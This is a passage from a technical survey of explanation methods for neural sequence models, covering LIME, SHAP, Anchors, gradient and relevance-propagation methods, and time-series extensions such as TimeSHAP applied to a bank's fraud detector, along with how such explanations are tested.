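# Model-agnostic explanations and network architecture: what they miss in sequence models and how they can be adapted

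## Two ways to explain a neural network's output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes down the rule by which the trained network turns an input into an output. People who rely on the outputs often want to know why the network produced a particular one, such as why it scored a payment as fraud or classified a film review as positive. Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that builds methods for answering such questions. Most of these methods return an *attribution*, a score for each part of the input that measures how much that part contributed to the output. In a text, the parts are words or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

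Explanation methods, or explainers, fall into two broad types. A *model-agnostic explainer* sends inputs to the network, records the outputs and works only from those pairs, so it can be applied to any model, including ones that are not neural networks. An *architecture-specific explainer* follows the computation through the network's layers, using rules designed for particular internal operations. The difference matters for networks that process sequences, such as sentences, payment histories or DNA, because the main designs for these networks handle order and memory differently. Model-agnostic explainers deliberately ignore those differences, and researchers disagree about whether they lose anything by doing so.

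Part of the disagreement is about the goal of an explanation. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks to people. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the aim of attribution as understanding a network's input-output behaviour. Two networks could give the same output for every possible input but compute it by different internal steps. An explainer that only queries the networks cannot tell them apart, but that is not a fault if the goal is to explain what the output depends on. Faithfulness in this weaker sense, how well an explanation reflects what the output depends on, is also easier to test.

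### Queries, gradients and layers

Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution formally. Let $F$ be a function from an input of $n$ numbers to a score between 0 and 1. An attribution of $F(x)$ is a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$, relative to a baseline input $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image. The definition includes a baseline because claiming that a word mattered means comparing the output with what it would have been without the word.

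How an explainer can produce such a list depends on its access to the network. Explainers that need the least access only query it. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) describes an explainer of this kind, developed at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The explainer had to serve many clients and use cases, and it might reach a client's model only through an inference API, which accepts inputs and returns scores.

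With somewhat more access, an explainer can use gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when each input number changes slightly, and the software libraries that train networks compute it automatically. A simple *gradient-based explainer*, Gradient×Input, multiplies each input number by its gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function goes flat at $x=1$, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

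$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, and computing them takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. The user does not need to know the network's layout but does need derivatives, which an ordinary decision tree does not have and a remote API normally does not return.

Someone who knows a network's layers fully can use methods such as *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP passes the output score backward one layer at a time until the whole score is divided among the inputs. At each layer, it uses a hand-written rule to divide each unit's share among the units that fed into it.

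Strictly, only explainers that work from queries are model-agnostic, but the literature uses the term more loosely. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, apply it to Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, all of which need derivatives. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who did most to promote the term, mention gradients as an example in a passage of *Nothing Else Matters* about treating the model as a black box. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, apply the term to a version of LRP that works through the network's computation graph, the record of every arithmetic operation behind an output. They mean that a new architecture requires no new code as long as it is built from familiar operations. This is a real advantage, but the method still needs access to the network's internals, so a bank that can only query its supplier's model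 could not use it.

### LIME and Shapley values

The best-known model-agnostic explainer is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simple model that imitates the network in the neighbourhood of one input, and offers the surrogate as the explanation. Given a sentence, LIME first makes a large number of *perturbations*, changed copies of the sentence with random words missing. It queries the network on each copy and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original sentence. Then it fits a linear model with one coefficient per word to the weighted results. A positive coefficient means that, in this neighbourhood, the word's presence tends to go with a higher score. Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

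$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ is the network, $z$ a perturbed sentence, $z'$ the list of ones and zeros that records which words remain, $D$ a distance, and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity; for text it simply caps the number of words with a nonzero coefficient. How closely $g$ predicts $f$ on the perturbed copies is the surrogate's *fidelity*.

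In one of the original demonstrations of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction put high weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and LIME revealed it using only queries, with no knowledge of the classifier's internals.

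They also acknowledge that no explanation in terms of present and absent image patches can account for a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tone belongs to no particular patch. And if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear surrogate that is faithful to it. For text, LIME also treats a sentence as a bag of words, so it records which words are present but not their positions.

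LIME's weighting of the perturbed copies is a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked whether principle could settle it. They consider any surrogate of the additive form $g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i$, where $\phi_i$ is the score of part $i$, and impose three conditions. The scores must add up to the output being explained, once one includes the base value $\phi_0$. A part that is missing from the input must score zero. And if the model changes so that a part's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall. Only one set of scores meets all three, namely the Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players:

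$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all parts, or features, and $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already stated this in a form that is easier to picture. The features are added one at a time, in every possible order, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added.

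KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way of computing these values with LIME's machinery. It is again a weighted linear regression on perturbed copies, but with no complexity penalty and with a derived weight in place of LIME's exponential one. For $M$ features, a copy that keeps $|z'|$ of them gets the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies that keep almost all or almost none of the input. The empty and complete inputs have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model's output exactly on both. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features, about a million for a twenty-word sentence, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of the subsets.

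This account doesn't define $f(S)$ for the many networks that cannot accept an input with missing features, which causes trouble for sequence models. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the features that are present. To estimate it, they usually assume that features are independent and replace the missing ones with values from other data or with averages, which produces a hybrid input. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that some hybrids may be very different from anything in the network's training data, and guessed that this could distort the scores.

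### A two-word example, and Anchors

A small invented case makes the arithmetic concrete and shows a weakness of additive scores. Suppose a sentiment model gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", −2 to "bad" and +2 to "not bad". There are two orders in which to add the words. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0 to −1, a change of −1; if it comes second, it moves the score from −2 to +2, a change of +4. Its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. For "bad" the two changes are −2 and +3, and the average is 0.5. The values add up to 2, as they must. The additive surrogate built from them does badly on the single words:

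| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | 1.5 |
| "bad" | −2 | 0.5 |
| "not bad" | 2 | 2 |

Both words look positive although each is negative by itself. Together they are worth 5 more than the sum of their separate effects (2 against −3), and the Shapley value adds half of this difference to each word's separate effect. This gives −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for "not" and −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 for "bad". The calculation is correct, but two numbers are not enough to record two separate effects and an interaction. The *leave-one-out score*, the change in output when one part of the input is removed, is no better here. It is 4 for "not" and 3 for "bad", which add up to far more than the output of 2.

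The pattern occurs in real models. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used LIME to explain why a recurrent network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad", although they note that only the combination is responsible. This information is lost because the explanation is additive, not because the network is recurrent. A lookup table with the four entries above would receive the same Shapley values as a network that computes them, because explainers of this kind satisfy *implementation invariance*, the requirement that two models computing the same function receive the same explanation. Showing that a model-agnostic explainer misses something *architectural* therefore requires more evidence than this example.

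Two years later the same team made the misleading "not" their argument for a different kind of explanation. A reader who sees a positive weight on "not" may expect the word to help in other sentences, which it does not. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore return a rule instead of a set of scores. An anchor is a set of conditions $A$, true of the input $x$, that suffices for the output with high probability:

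$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\bigl(f(z) = f(x)\bigr) \ge \tau$$

$\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ is a distribution of perturbed inputs that all satisfy the rule, and $\tau$ is a threshold that they set to 0.95. The probability on the left is the anchor's precision. Its coverage is the share of all perturbed inputs to which the rule applies, and among rules that are precise enough, the method selects for wide coverage. For a recurrent sentiment classifier and the sentence "This movie is not bad.", the anchor is the pair "not" and "bad". The prediction almost always stays positive when both words are kept and the rest vary. As in the invented example, neither word would be enough alone.

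The algorithm searches for an anchor by starting with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adding one condition at a time. It uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to find the candidate with the highest precision, so that it spends its queries on the rules that are hard to tell apart. Where LIME deletes words, the text version of anchors replaces them with random words of the same part of speech, favouring similar ones, which keeps the sentence coherent and its length unchanged. In a user study, people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations. However, an anchor does not measure the size of a feature's influence, and it can contain only conditions that someone has listed in advance. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained why a tagger labelled "play" a verb, the anchor was a condition on the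 previous word, which was available only because they had included neighbouring tags in the list of possible conditions.

### Three designs for reading a sequence

A *recurrent network* takes the sequence one element at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current input $x_t$ with its *hidden state* $h_{t-1}$, a list of numbers that serves as its memory of earlier inputs, to compute a new hidden state $h_t$. The common variants, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and gated recurrent units (GRUs), add gates, which are multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory is kept and how much new input enters at each step. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, stresses the practical drawback that $h_3$ cannot be computed until $h_2$ is known, nor $h_2$ until $h_1$ is, so training time grows with the length of the sequence however much hardware is available. The important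 consequence for explanation is that whatever the first element contributes to the final output has to pass through every hidden state in between.

The *transformer*, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, has no running memory of that kind. Its central operation is *attention*. For each position the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of all positions, converts the results into positive weights that sum to one (a function called softmax does the conversion), and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

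$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The original encoder ran eight of these operations in parallel in each of its six layers. A weighted sum ignores order, so the network first adds a position code to each token's vector. When generating text, it also blocks attention to later positions. Any two positions that are allowed to interact can do so within a single layer, however far apart they are. Computation grows with the square of the sequence length because each position is compared with every other.

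A *state space model* returns to a running memory but updates it by a simpler rule. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, developed the version that most of the explanation literature has taken up. In the notation of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, its core is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output at step $t$. In earlier state space models the three matrices were the same at every step. Mamba computes them from the input, so that it can hold on to some tokens and let others fade. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes the mechanism in the successor model, Mamba-2, as a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and multiplies the old state. The update is linear in the hidden state, but because the multipliers themselves depend on the input, the output is not a linear function of the input. Gu and Dao compare sequence models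 by how far they compress what came before. Attention does not compress at all and stores the entire context, while a recurrent model has a state of fixed size and can be only as good as what that state has kept.

All three designs are, from outside, functions from a sequence to an output, and a model-agnostic explainer can treat them identically.

### What each side claims

Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 position paper treats that uniformity as the main reason to separate the explanation from the model. The usual alternative at the time was to use only models simple enough to read directly. If the explainer needs only the model's inputs and outputs, engineers can choose whatever model suits the task. The explanation can use units that people understand, such as words, even where the model works on unreadable vectors. A team can replace its model and keep the same kind of explanation, so users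 don't have to learn a new one. It can also compare a new candidate's explanations directly with the current model's, as the paper does with a logistic regression and an LSTM on the same sentence. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who introduced *RISE*, a method that scores image regions by masking them at random, argue on engineering grounds that an explainer outside the network does not have to be re-implemented for each architecture.

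The argument for model-agnostic explanations also applies to architectures that do not exist yet. People who expect much more capable AI systems, and worry about controlling them, have a particular reason to care, since the dominant design might change and attention-specific methods would then no longer apply. The usual objection is that general descriptions are less informative. Any model can be described as an abstract computer, but hardly anything useful follows from a description that fits every model, and the informative facts about a network may well lie in its particular structure. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single outputs can contradict one another, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently in different contexts. They also acknowledge that the law or ethics may demand an exact explanation in some settings, which a local approximation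 cannot provide.

Supporters of model-specific explainers claim that they are accurate and fast. In their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) say these explainers have the advantage that they can use details of the model to give better explanations. Bento and colleagues, who built a model-agnostic explainer, describe the aim of model-specific methods in much the same way. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that perturbation methods need many evaluations for a single explanation and that plain gradients are noisy, and they argue for deriving the method from the network's structure.

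The gain in speed is easy to verify in simple cases. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its distance from the average, and needs no sampling. For a function that returns the largest of $M$ inputs, Lundberg and Lee reduced the number of steps from the order of $M2^M$ to $M^2$. At the scale of language models, *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends relevance propagation to attention and takes about as much computation as one backward pass, the sweep that computes a gradient. Exact Shapley values take exponential time to compute, but LIME and KernelSHAP avoid this by sampling, which introduces random error. Lee and Millan Arias therefore seem to overstate the problem when they call LIME and SHAP intractable for high-dimensional data because of exponential computation. Sampling can still be slow. In 2016,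 LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 samples, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network.

Tailored methods also take continuing work to maintain. Lee and Millan Arias report that in late 2025 the software for AttnLRP supported Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, and that each of these needed its own modified copy of the model's code. They propose writing rules for elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers as earlier software did. With 47 such rules they covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in the computation graphs of 15 architectures, including Mamba. If that coverage holds up as designs change, it removes much of the objection about upkeep, though not the one about access.

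### Testing an explanation by removing things

The most common tests of an explanation's accuracy come from Petsiuk and colleagues. The *deletion test* removes parts of the input in order of their attributed importance, highest first, and records the model's output after each removal. If the explanation identified the parts the output depends on, the output should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. The *insertion test* starts from an empty or uninformative input and adds the parts in the same order, so a large area is good. Part of the tests' appeal was that neither measures whether people agree with the explanation, since a network may recognise a cow by the grass, in which case an explanation that highlights the grass is correct.

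Removing part of an input, however, means replacing it with something, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the replacement can itself supply evidence. For example, a classifier may report a balloon when an oval region is revealed on a plain background. They start insertion from a blurred image to avoid sharp edges, but use a constant colour for deletion because a good network can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion stays close to the real input for its first steps and favours sharply focused maps, while insertion begins far from any real input and favours maps that spread importance more widely. The paper uses this difference to explain why RISE leads on insertion while its own method leads on deletion. A ranking of explainers may therefore depend as much on the test as on the explainers.

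Sundararajan and colleagues were more pessimistic. When an output drops after part of the input is removed, the cause may be that the part mattered, or that the network was not trained on inputs like the altered one. They report that they could think of no empirical test that separated artefacts of the perturbation from faults in the model or the explainer, so they turned to axioms. Removal tests also risk being circular when they compare explainers that include perturbation methods, because an explainer that masks inputs in the same way as the test has an advantage.

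Both tests also use only the order of the scores. In the invented example, the Shapley values rank "not" (1.5) above "bad" (0.5). Deleting "not" first takes the output from 2 to −2 and then to 0, while deleting "bad" first takes it from 2 to −1 and then to 0, so the Shapley order does better on the deletion test. It also does better on the insertion test. But an explainer that scored each word by its effect when it appears alone, −1 for "not" and −2 for "bad", would produce the same order and get the same test results, even though its scores are both negative and the Shapley values are both positive.

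## A fraud detector with memory: extending SHAP to whole sequences

In an account takeover, a fraudster gets into someone else's bank account and moves money out. The transfer itself may look ordinary, and the evidence often lies in the events just before it, such as a password change followed by a login from an unfamiliar place. Bento and colleagues developed TimeSHAP to explain a recurrent network that scores transactions for this kind of fraud. A GRU layer reads a client's history one event at a time, carrying a hidden state from each event to the next, and a small classifier turns that state into a fraud score. About 70% of the roughly 20 million events in the data are logins, 20% are transactions and 10% are enrollments, which include password changes and logins on new devices. On test data, the model caught 79.9% of the fraud and wrongly flagged 0.89% of the legitimate cases.

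### What the current event leaves out

The score at step $t$ depends on the current event $x_t$ and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. KernelSHAP needs a list of features to switch on and off. The obvious choice is the fields of the current event, such as the amount, the location and the client's age, but then $h_{t-1}$ is the same in every query. The base value $\phi_0$ therefore includes whatever the network carried over from earlier events, and the SHAP values divide up only the difference that the current event makes.

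One client's history shows how much an explanation of the final transaction alone can miss. The model gave a fraud score of 0.84 to the transaction at the end of a 286-event history. When Bento and colleagues attributed that score across the whole history, the transaction itself received 0.001. An enrollment four events earlier received 0.48, and the transaction just before the final one received 0.24. The enrollment had been followed directly by a login and two transactions, and fraud analysts know the start of this sequence from many stolen accounts. The model had enough evidence to flag the account before the final transaction arrived. KernelSHAP, applied to the final transaction alone, would presumably have returned a base value near 0.84 and feature scores near zero.

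Bento and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with the hidden state. An explainer can freeze it and vary only the current event, as an earlier study of intensive-care patients did, which leads to the problem just described. It can also treat the whole hidden state as one extra feature and switch it off like any other, but then the entire past gets a single score. In the 286-event history, that score would probably be close to the entire output, and it would not show that the enrollment mattered more than a login from months before. This option also requires an interface that lets the explainer set the hidden state, which a remote scoring service is unlikely to offer. TimeSHAP instead changes events anywhere in the history and lets the network recompute its hidden states.

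### Switching off features, events and cells

Write the history as a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows, one per feature, and $l$ columns, one per event. Let $B$ be a matrix of the same size in which every column holds the average feature values from the training data. (No client could produce such an average of logins and transfers.) A list $z$ of ones and zeros records what to keep, and $D_z$ is the matrix with $z$ on its diagonal. To score features, TimeSHAP queries the network on

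$$h_X^f(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)B$$

and to score events it uses

$$h_X^e(z) = X D_z + B(I - D_z)$$

Multiplying from the left keeps or replaces whole rows, so the client's age is replaced in every event at once, while multiplying from the right keeps or replaces whole columns, so all of an event's features are replaced together. The rest is ordinary KernelSHAP. Feature scores and event scores have the same total, $f(X) - f(B)$, because both calculations start from the all-average history and end at the real one.

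An analyst may want a score for a single value, such as the amount of one transfer. A history of 60 events with 10 features has 600 such values, or cells, far too many to score separately. TimeSHAP therefore scores events and features first and keeps those whose scores exceed a threshold. Suppose this leaves two events and three features, and the oldest 53 events already form a single block. The six cells where an important event meets an important feature get individual scores. The remaining cells of each important event form one group, as do the remaining cells of each important feature, and all other cells outside the block form one more. Including the block, there are 13 units to score.

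The shortcut assumes that the important cells lie at those crossings. A feature that raises the score at one event and lowers it at another could have a small total contribution, and its cells would be lumped into a group. Where the assumption holds, the result can be very specific. In a history of 47 events with a fraud score of 0.57, one of more than 2,000 cells, the amount of the final transaction, contributed 0.21.

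### Pruning the distant past

Bento and colleagues allowed 32,000 queries per explanation, enough for exact Shapley values on histories of up to about 15 events. The median history that the model flagged had 138.5. To shorten the list, TimeSHAP merges the oldest events into one block, and it decides where the block ends as follows:

1. Cut the history just before the most recent event, which leaves an old block and a recent block.
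2. Query the network four times: with both blocks averaged out, with only the old block intact, with only the recent block intact, and with the full history.
3. Compute the Shapley value of the old block from the four outputs.
4. If its absolute value is below a tolerance $\eta$, stop and treat the old block as a single unit from then on. Otherwise move the cut one event earlier and repeat.

In an invented example, the model outputs 0.05 with neither block, 0.07 with only the old block, 0.80 with only the recent block and 0.84 with both. Restoring the old block raises the score by 0.02 if it comes first and by 0.04 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.03. The recent block's Shapley value is the average of 0.75 and 0.77, which is 0.76. The two values add up to 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search would stop here because the old block's value is below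 it. With 0.025, the tolerance Bento and colleagues chose, the search continues, and the newest event in the old block moves to the recent one.

They tried several tolerances on 1,000 flagged histories. The last column below shows how much the scores varied over ten runs, as a multiple of the average score.

| Tolerance | Median number of units | Histories short enough for exact values | Relative variation |
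|---|---|---|---|
| no pruning | 138.5 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 33 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 14 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

The often-repeated result that pruning shrinks flagged histories to 10% of their length is based on the median, which falls from 138.5 to 14. The average falls less, from 182.1 to 32.9, and the longest history still had 1,130 units after pruning at a tolerance of 0.025. Even at that tolerance, the scores varied between runs by nearly as much as their average size, so users should be wary of small differences in score between events.

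Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object in *WindowSHAP* that pruning assumes the earliest steps matter least, which need not be true of an anomaly early in a recording. Bento and colleagues do justify pruning by saying that recurrent networks seldom retain the distant past, but their algorithm checks this for each history. If an early event matters, a block that contains it will normally exceed the tolerance, and the cut keeps moving back until it has passed the event. The drawback is a long list of units with noisy scores. A more serious problem is that the check uses only the block's total, so an old event that adds 0.2 to the fraud score and another that subtracts 0.2 could cancel out and be pruned together.

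### What the explanations revealed, and who checked them

In the histories that the model flagged, the most recent event accounted for 41% of the score on average and earlier events for 59%. Most of that 59% came from the four events before the last. Events more than five steps back contributed about zero on average, although in a fair number of histories an event up to 20 steps back had a large contribution. Among the features, the type of transaction had the largest average contribution (0.29), followed by the type of event (0.092) and the client's age (0.090).

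The age score worried the team enough to run a bias audit, which found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. Prompting this audit was probably the most useful thing TimeSHAP did at Feedzai, but the evidence of harm came from the audit itself. Older people are also more often victims of fraud, so age could get a large score even in a model that uses it accurately.

Bento and colleagues validate their explanations mainly with domain knowledge. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of enrollment, login and transaction, and would have expected the features that came out as important. This is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. The team also notes that two features that scored exactly zero had the same value in every history. But any explainer that masks features with their average would score these zero, because replacing a constant with its average changes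 nothing. The team did not run a deletion test or try the method on a model whose reasons they knew in advance.

Other groups have since run such tests, and the results generally favor TimeSHAP over plain KernelSHAP. Nayebi and colleagues found that TimeSHAP did better on a recurrent model that predicts recovery from brain injury. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) ran deletion tests on four datasets with a bidirectional LSTM, a transformer and Mamba. TimeSHAP beat KernelSHAP in all twelve combinations of dataset and model.

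In both comparisons KernelSHAP received the whole sequence, with every variable at every time step as a separate feature. The fact that it could run this way shows that black-box explanation had not failed on the fraud detector. KernelSHAP had received too little of the input, although Bento and colleagues write that it does not suit sequential settings. With the full history it works in principle, but Nayebi and colleagues needed about 90 GB of memory for a clinical model with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps. TimeSHAP does not need access to the GRU's internals, but the engineer has to know that the network has a memory, and the interface has to accept a complete history. The method would not work on a service that stored the hidden state itself and accepted only the next event.

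### Which unit should receive the score

Explaining a whole sequence requires dividing it into units to score. TimeSHAP's main unit is the event, which suits a bank because a single login or transfer means something to an analyst. A single heart monitor reading usually means little by itself, so WindowSHAP scores each variable over a window of time. Its dynamic version starts with one window per variable and splits any window with a large score in half. Merging ten adjacent hours into one window cut computing time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

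The gain in accuracy was less consistent. For a model that predicts dangerous pressure in the skull, altering the time points that WindowSHAP ranked highest raised the model's error more than twice as much as altering those ranked highest by KernelSHAP or TimeSHAP. For the brain-injury model, WindowSHAP did about as well as TimeSHAP, and for a model of hospital mortality, KernelSHAP did slightly better on one of two measures. Nayebi and colleagues consider it an advantage that neighbouring scores of opposite sign cancel within a window. This is right if the opposite signs are sampling noise, but if one reading really raised the predicted risk and the next lowered it, the window hides both effects.

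Fixed-length windows may also cut through a meaningful pattern. *SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first trains a separate network to find shapelets, short shapes that help tell the classes apart, and then computes Shapley values for the stretches of the series that match them. On synthetic series with planted patterns, it beat the second-best explainer by an average of 58% in area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards marking the pattern and little else. Most of the other explainers scored single time steps, so some of that gain may come from scoring segments of any kind, though Huang and colleagues found that equal-length segments did worse on two real datasets. The method handles one variable at a time and needs tuning for each dataset. It also learns its shapelets from the correct labels, so they reflect what separates the classes in the data, which may differ from what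 the model relies on.

In the most direct test of where to put segment boundaries, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series, using five datasets and four classifiers. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as the seven alternatives. Those alternatives look for changes in the signal and do not learn shapelets, so the result does not directly contradict Huang and colleagues. It does suggest that a new segmentation method should have to outperform equal-length segments before anyone adopts it.

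Kim and Park criticize how TimeSHAP handles variables. Evidence in sensor or market data often consists of several variables moving together for a while. An event score combines those variables with all the others present at that moment, while a cell score separates them. Kim and Park instead score groups of related variables over a stretch of time. They measure how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other in the training data, cluster the variables accordingly, and then cut the sequence separately for each cluster wherever the distribution of its values shifts. This reduces a ten-second electrocardiogram from 12,000 cells to about 32 units.

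On deletion tests with the two-way LSTM, GroupSegment-SHAP beat the next-best explainer by 9% to 61%, depending on the dataset. It also led on every dataset with the transformer and with Mamba, though in one case by only 2%. On electrical load data it ran 3.38 times faster than TimeSHAP. All the explainers had the same query budget, which probably favours those with few units, since each score then rests on more queries. In an ablation on the load data, the full method scored 25.9, compared with 23.3 when it used the same number of equal-length windows and 18.2 when it used single variables instead of groups. Grouping the variables therefore contributed most of the gain, which fits the finding of Papadeas and colleagues that the exact boundaries in time matter little.

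*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, scores every cell. Its scores add up to the reduction in the model's squared forecasting error rather than to the model's output, so a positive score means that a cell made the forecast more accurate. They can be computed only once the true outcome is known. To limit the number of model queries, the method starts from a fully masked input, restores the cells one at a time in random order, records the change at each step, and then repeats the process in reverse order. For 24 time steps and 14 variables, 337 queries yield one estimate for each of the 336 cells.

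In one of their tests, a forecast depended on one variable only around step 9 and on another only around step 17. TempShap placed their influences at 9.4 and 16.4 on average. GroupSegment-SHAP placed them at 13.0 and 11.5, in the wrong order and near the middle of the window. WindowSHAP could not separate the variables, but Zhao and colleagues ran it with windows that span every variable, whereas the original version scores each variable separately.

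This result looks like the reverse of Kim and Park's synthetic test, in which GroupSegment-SHAP recovered planted patterns 24.4% better than the next-best method. Kim and Park built those patterns from variable groups and time segments, which they acknowledge may favour their method. Zhao and colleagues planted their signal in a few cells and made the values independent from one step to the next, so that no neighbouring step could stand in for the right one. Each explainer did best on data whose true structure matched its own unit of explanation, so users can't tell from either test which unit suits a model whose structure is unknown.

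Deletion tests on real forecasts do not settle the matter either. Zhao and colleagues mainly compare TempShap with leave-one-out scores, which undervalue duplicated information. When two variables are near-copies, removing either one changes little because the other remains. In a synthetic case where the copies had a correlation of 0.98, leave-one-out scores credited the pair with about half of its joint value, while TempShap credited it with about all of it. On three real datasets and three types of model, TempShap's ranking beat the leave-one-out ranking in 26 of 27 runs. So did a cell-level estimator modelled on TimeSHAP, which suggests that the advantage comes from Shapley averaging over cells, not from the new sampling scheme.

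But those tests replaced deleted cells with their averages, just as TempShap does. When Zhao and colleagues filled the gaps with values predicted from the remaining cells, TempShap won only 11 of the 27 runs. In *GRAIL*, Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a similar dependence on the replacement method for units that a cardiologist would name, such as the sharp spike in a heartbeat. On synthetic series, their method had a faithfulness score of 0.87, higher than every rival, when the test regenerated the deleted regions realistically, but −0.18 when the test used a cruder replacement.

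Zhao and colleagues also examined whether recurrent networks rely more on recent input than other architectures do, which would matter for TimeSHAP's pruning. They compared an LSTM, a small transformer and a linear forecaster. The LSTM gave the most weight to recent steps on weather and exchange-rate data, and the transformer did so on data from power equipment. Most of the weight profiles were nearly flat across the 24 steps. A window this short reveals little about a bank history of several hundred events, but the results give no reason to expect a network to discount older input merely because it is recurrent.

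## Word order and event order: explainers that vary position and length

On the fraud detector and the hospital models, the explainers replaced some events with averages and left the rest in place. Explainers for text work similarly. Anchors replaces words with similar ones in the same positions, and LIME deletes words without reordering the rest. A word's score therefore measures the effect of removing the word, but not of moving it earlier, later or further from another word, so a network can depend heavily on order without this appearing in its explanation.

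Lu and Datta (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* with LSTMs trained on sequences of eight symbols. One learned to answer yes if the first two symbols match (the opening-pair model), another if any two neighbouring symbols match (the adjacent-pair model), and another if any symbol occurs twice (the any-pair model). Lu and Datta then explained the models' answers on 1,000 sequences such as 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, for which all the models correctly answer yes. The Shapley values were identical across the models, with equal scores for the first two symbols and zero for the other six.

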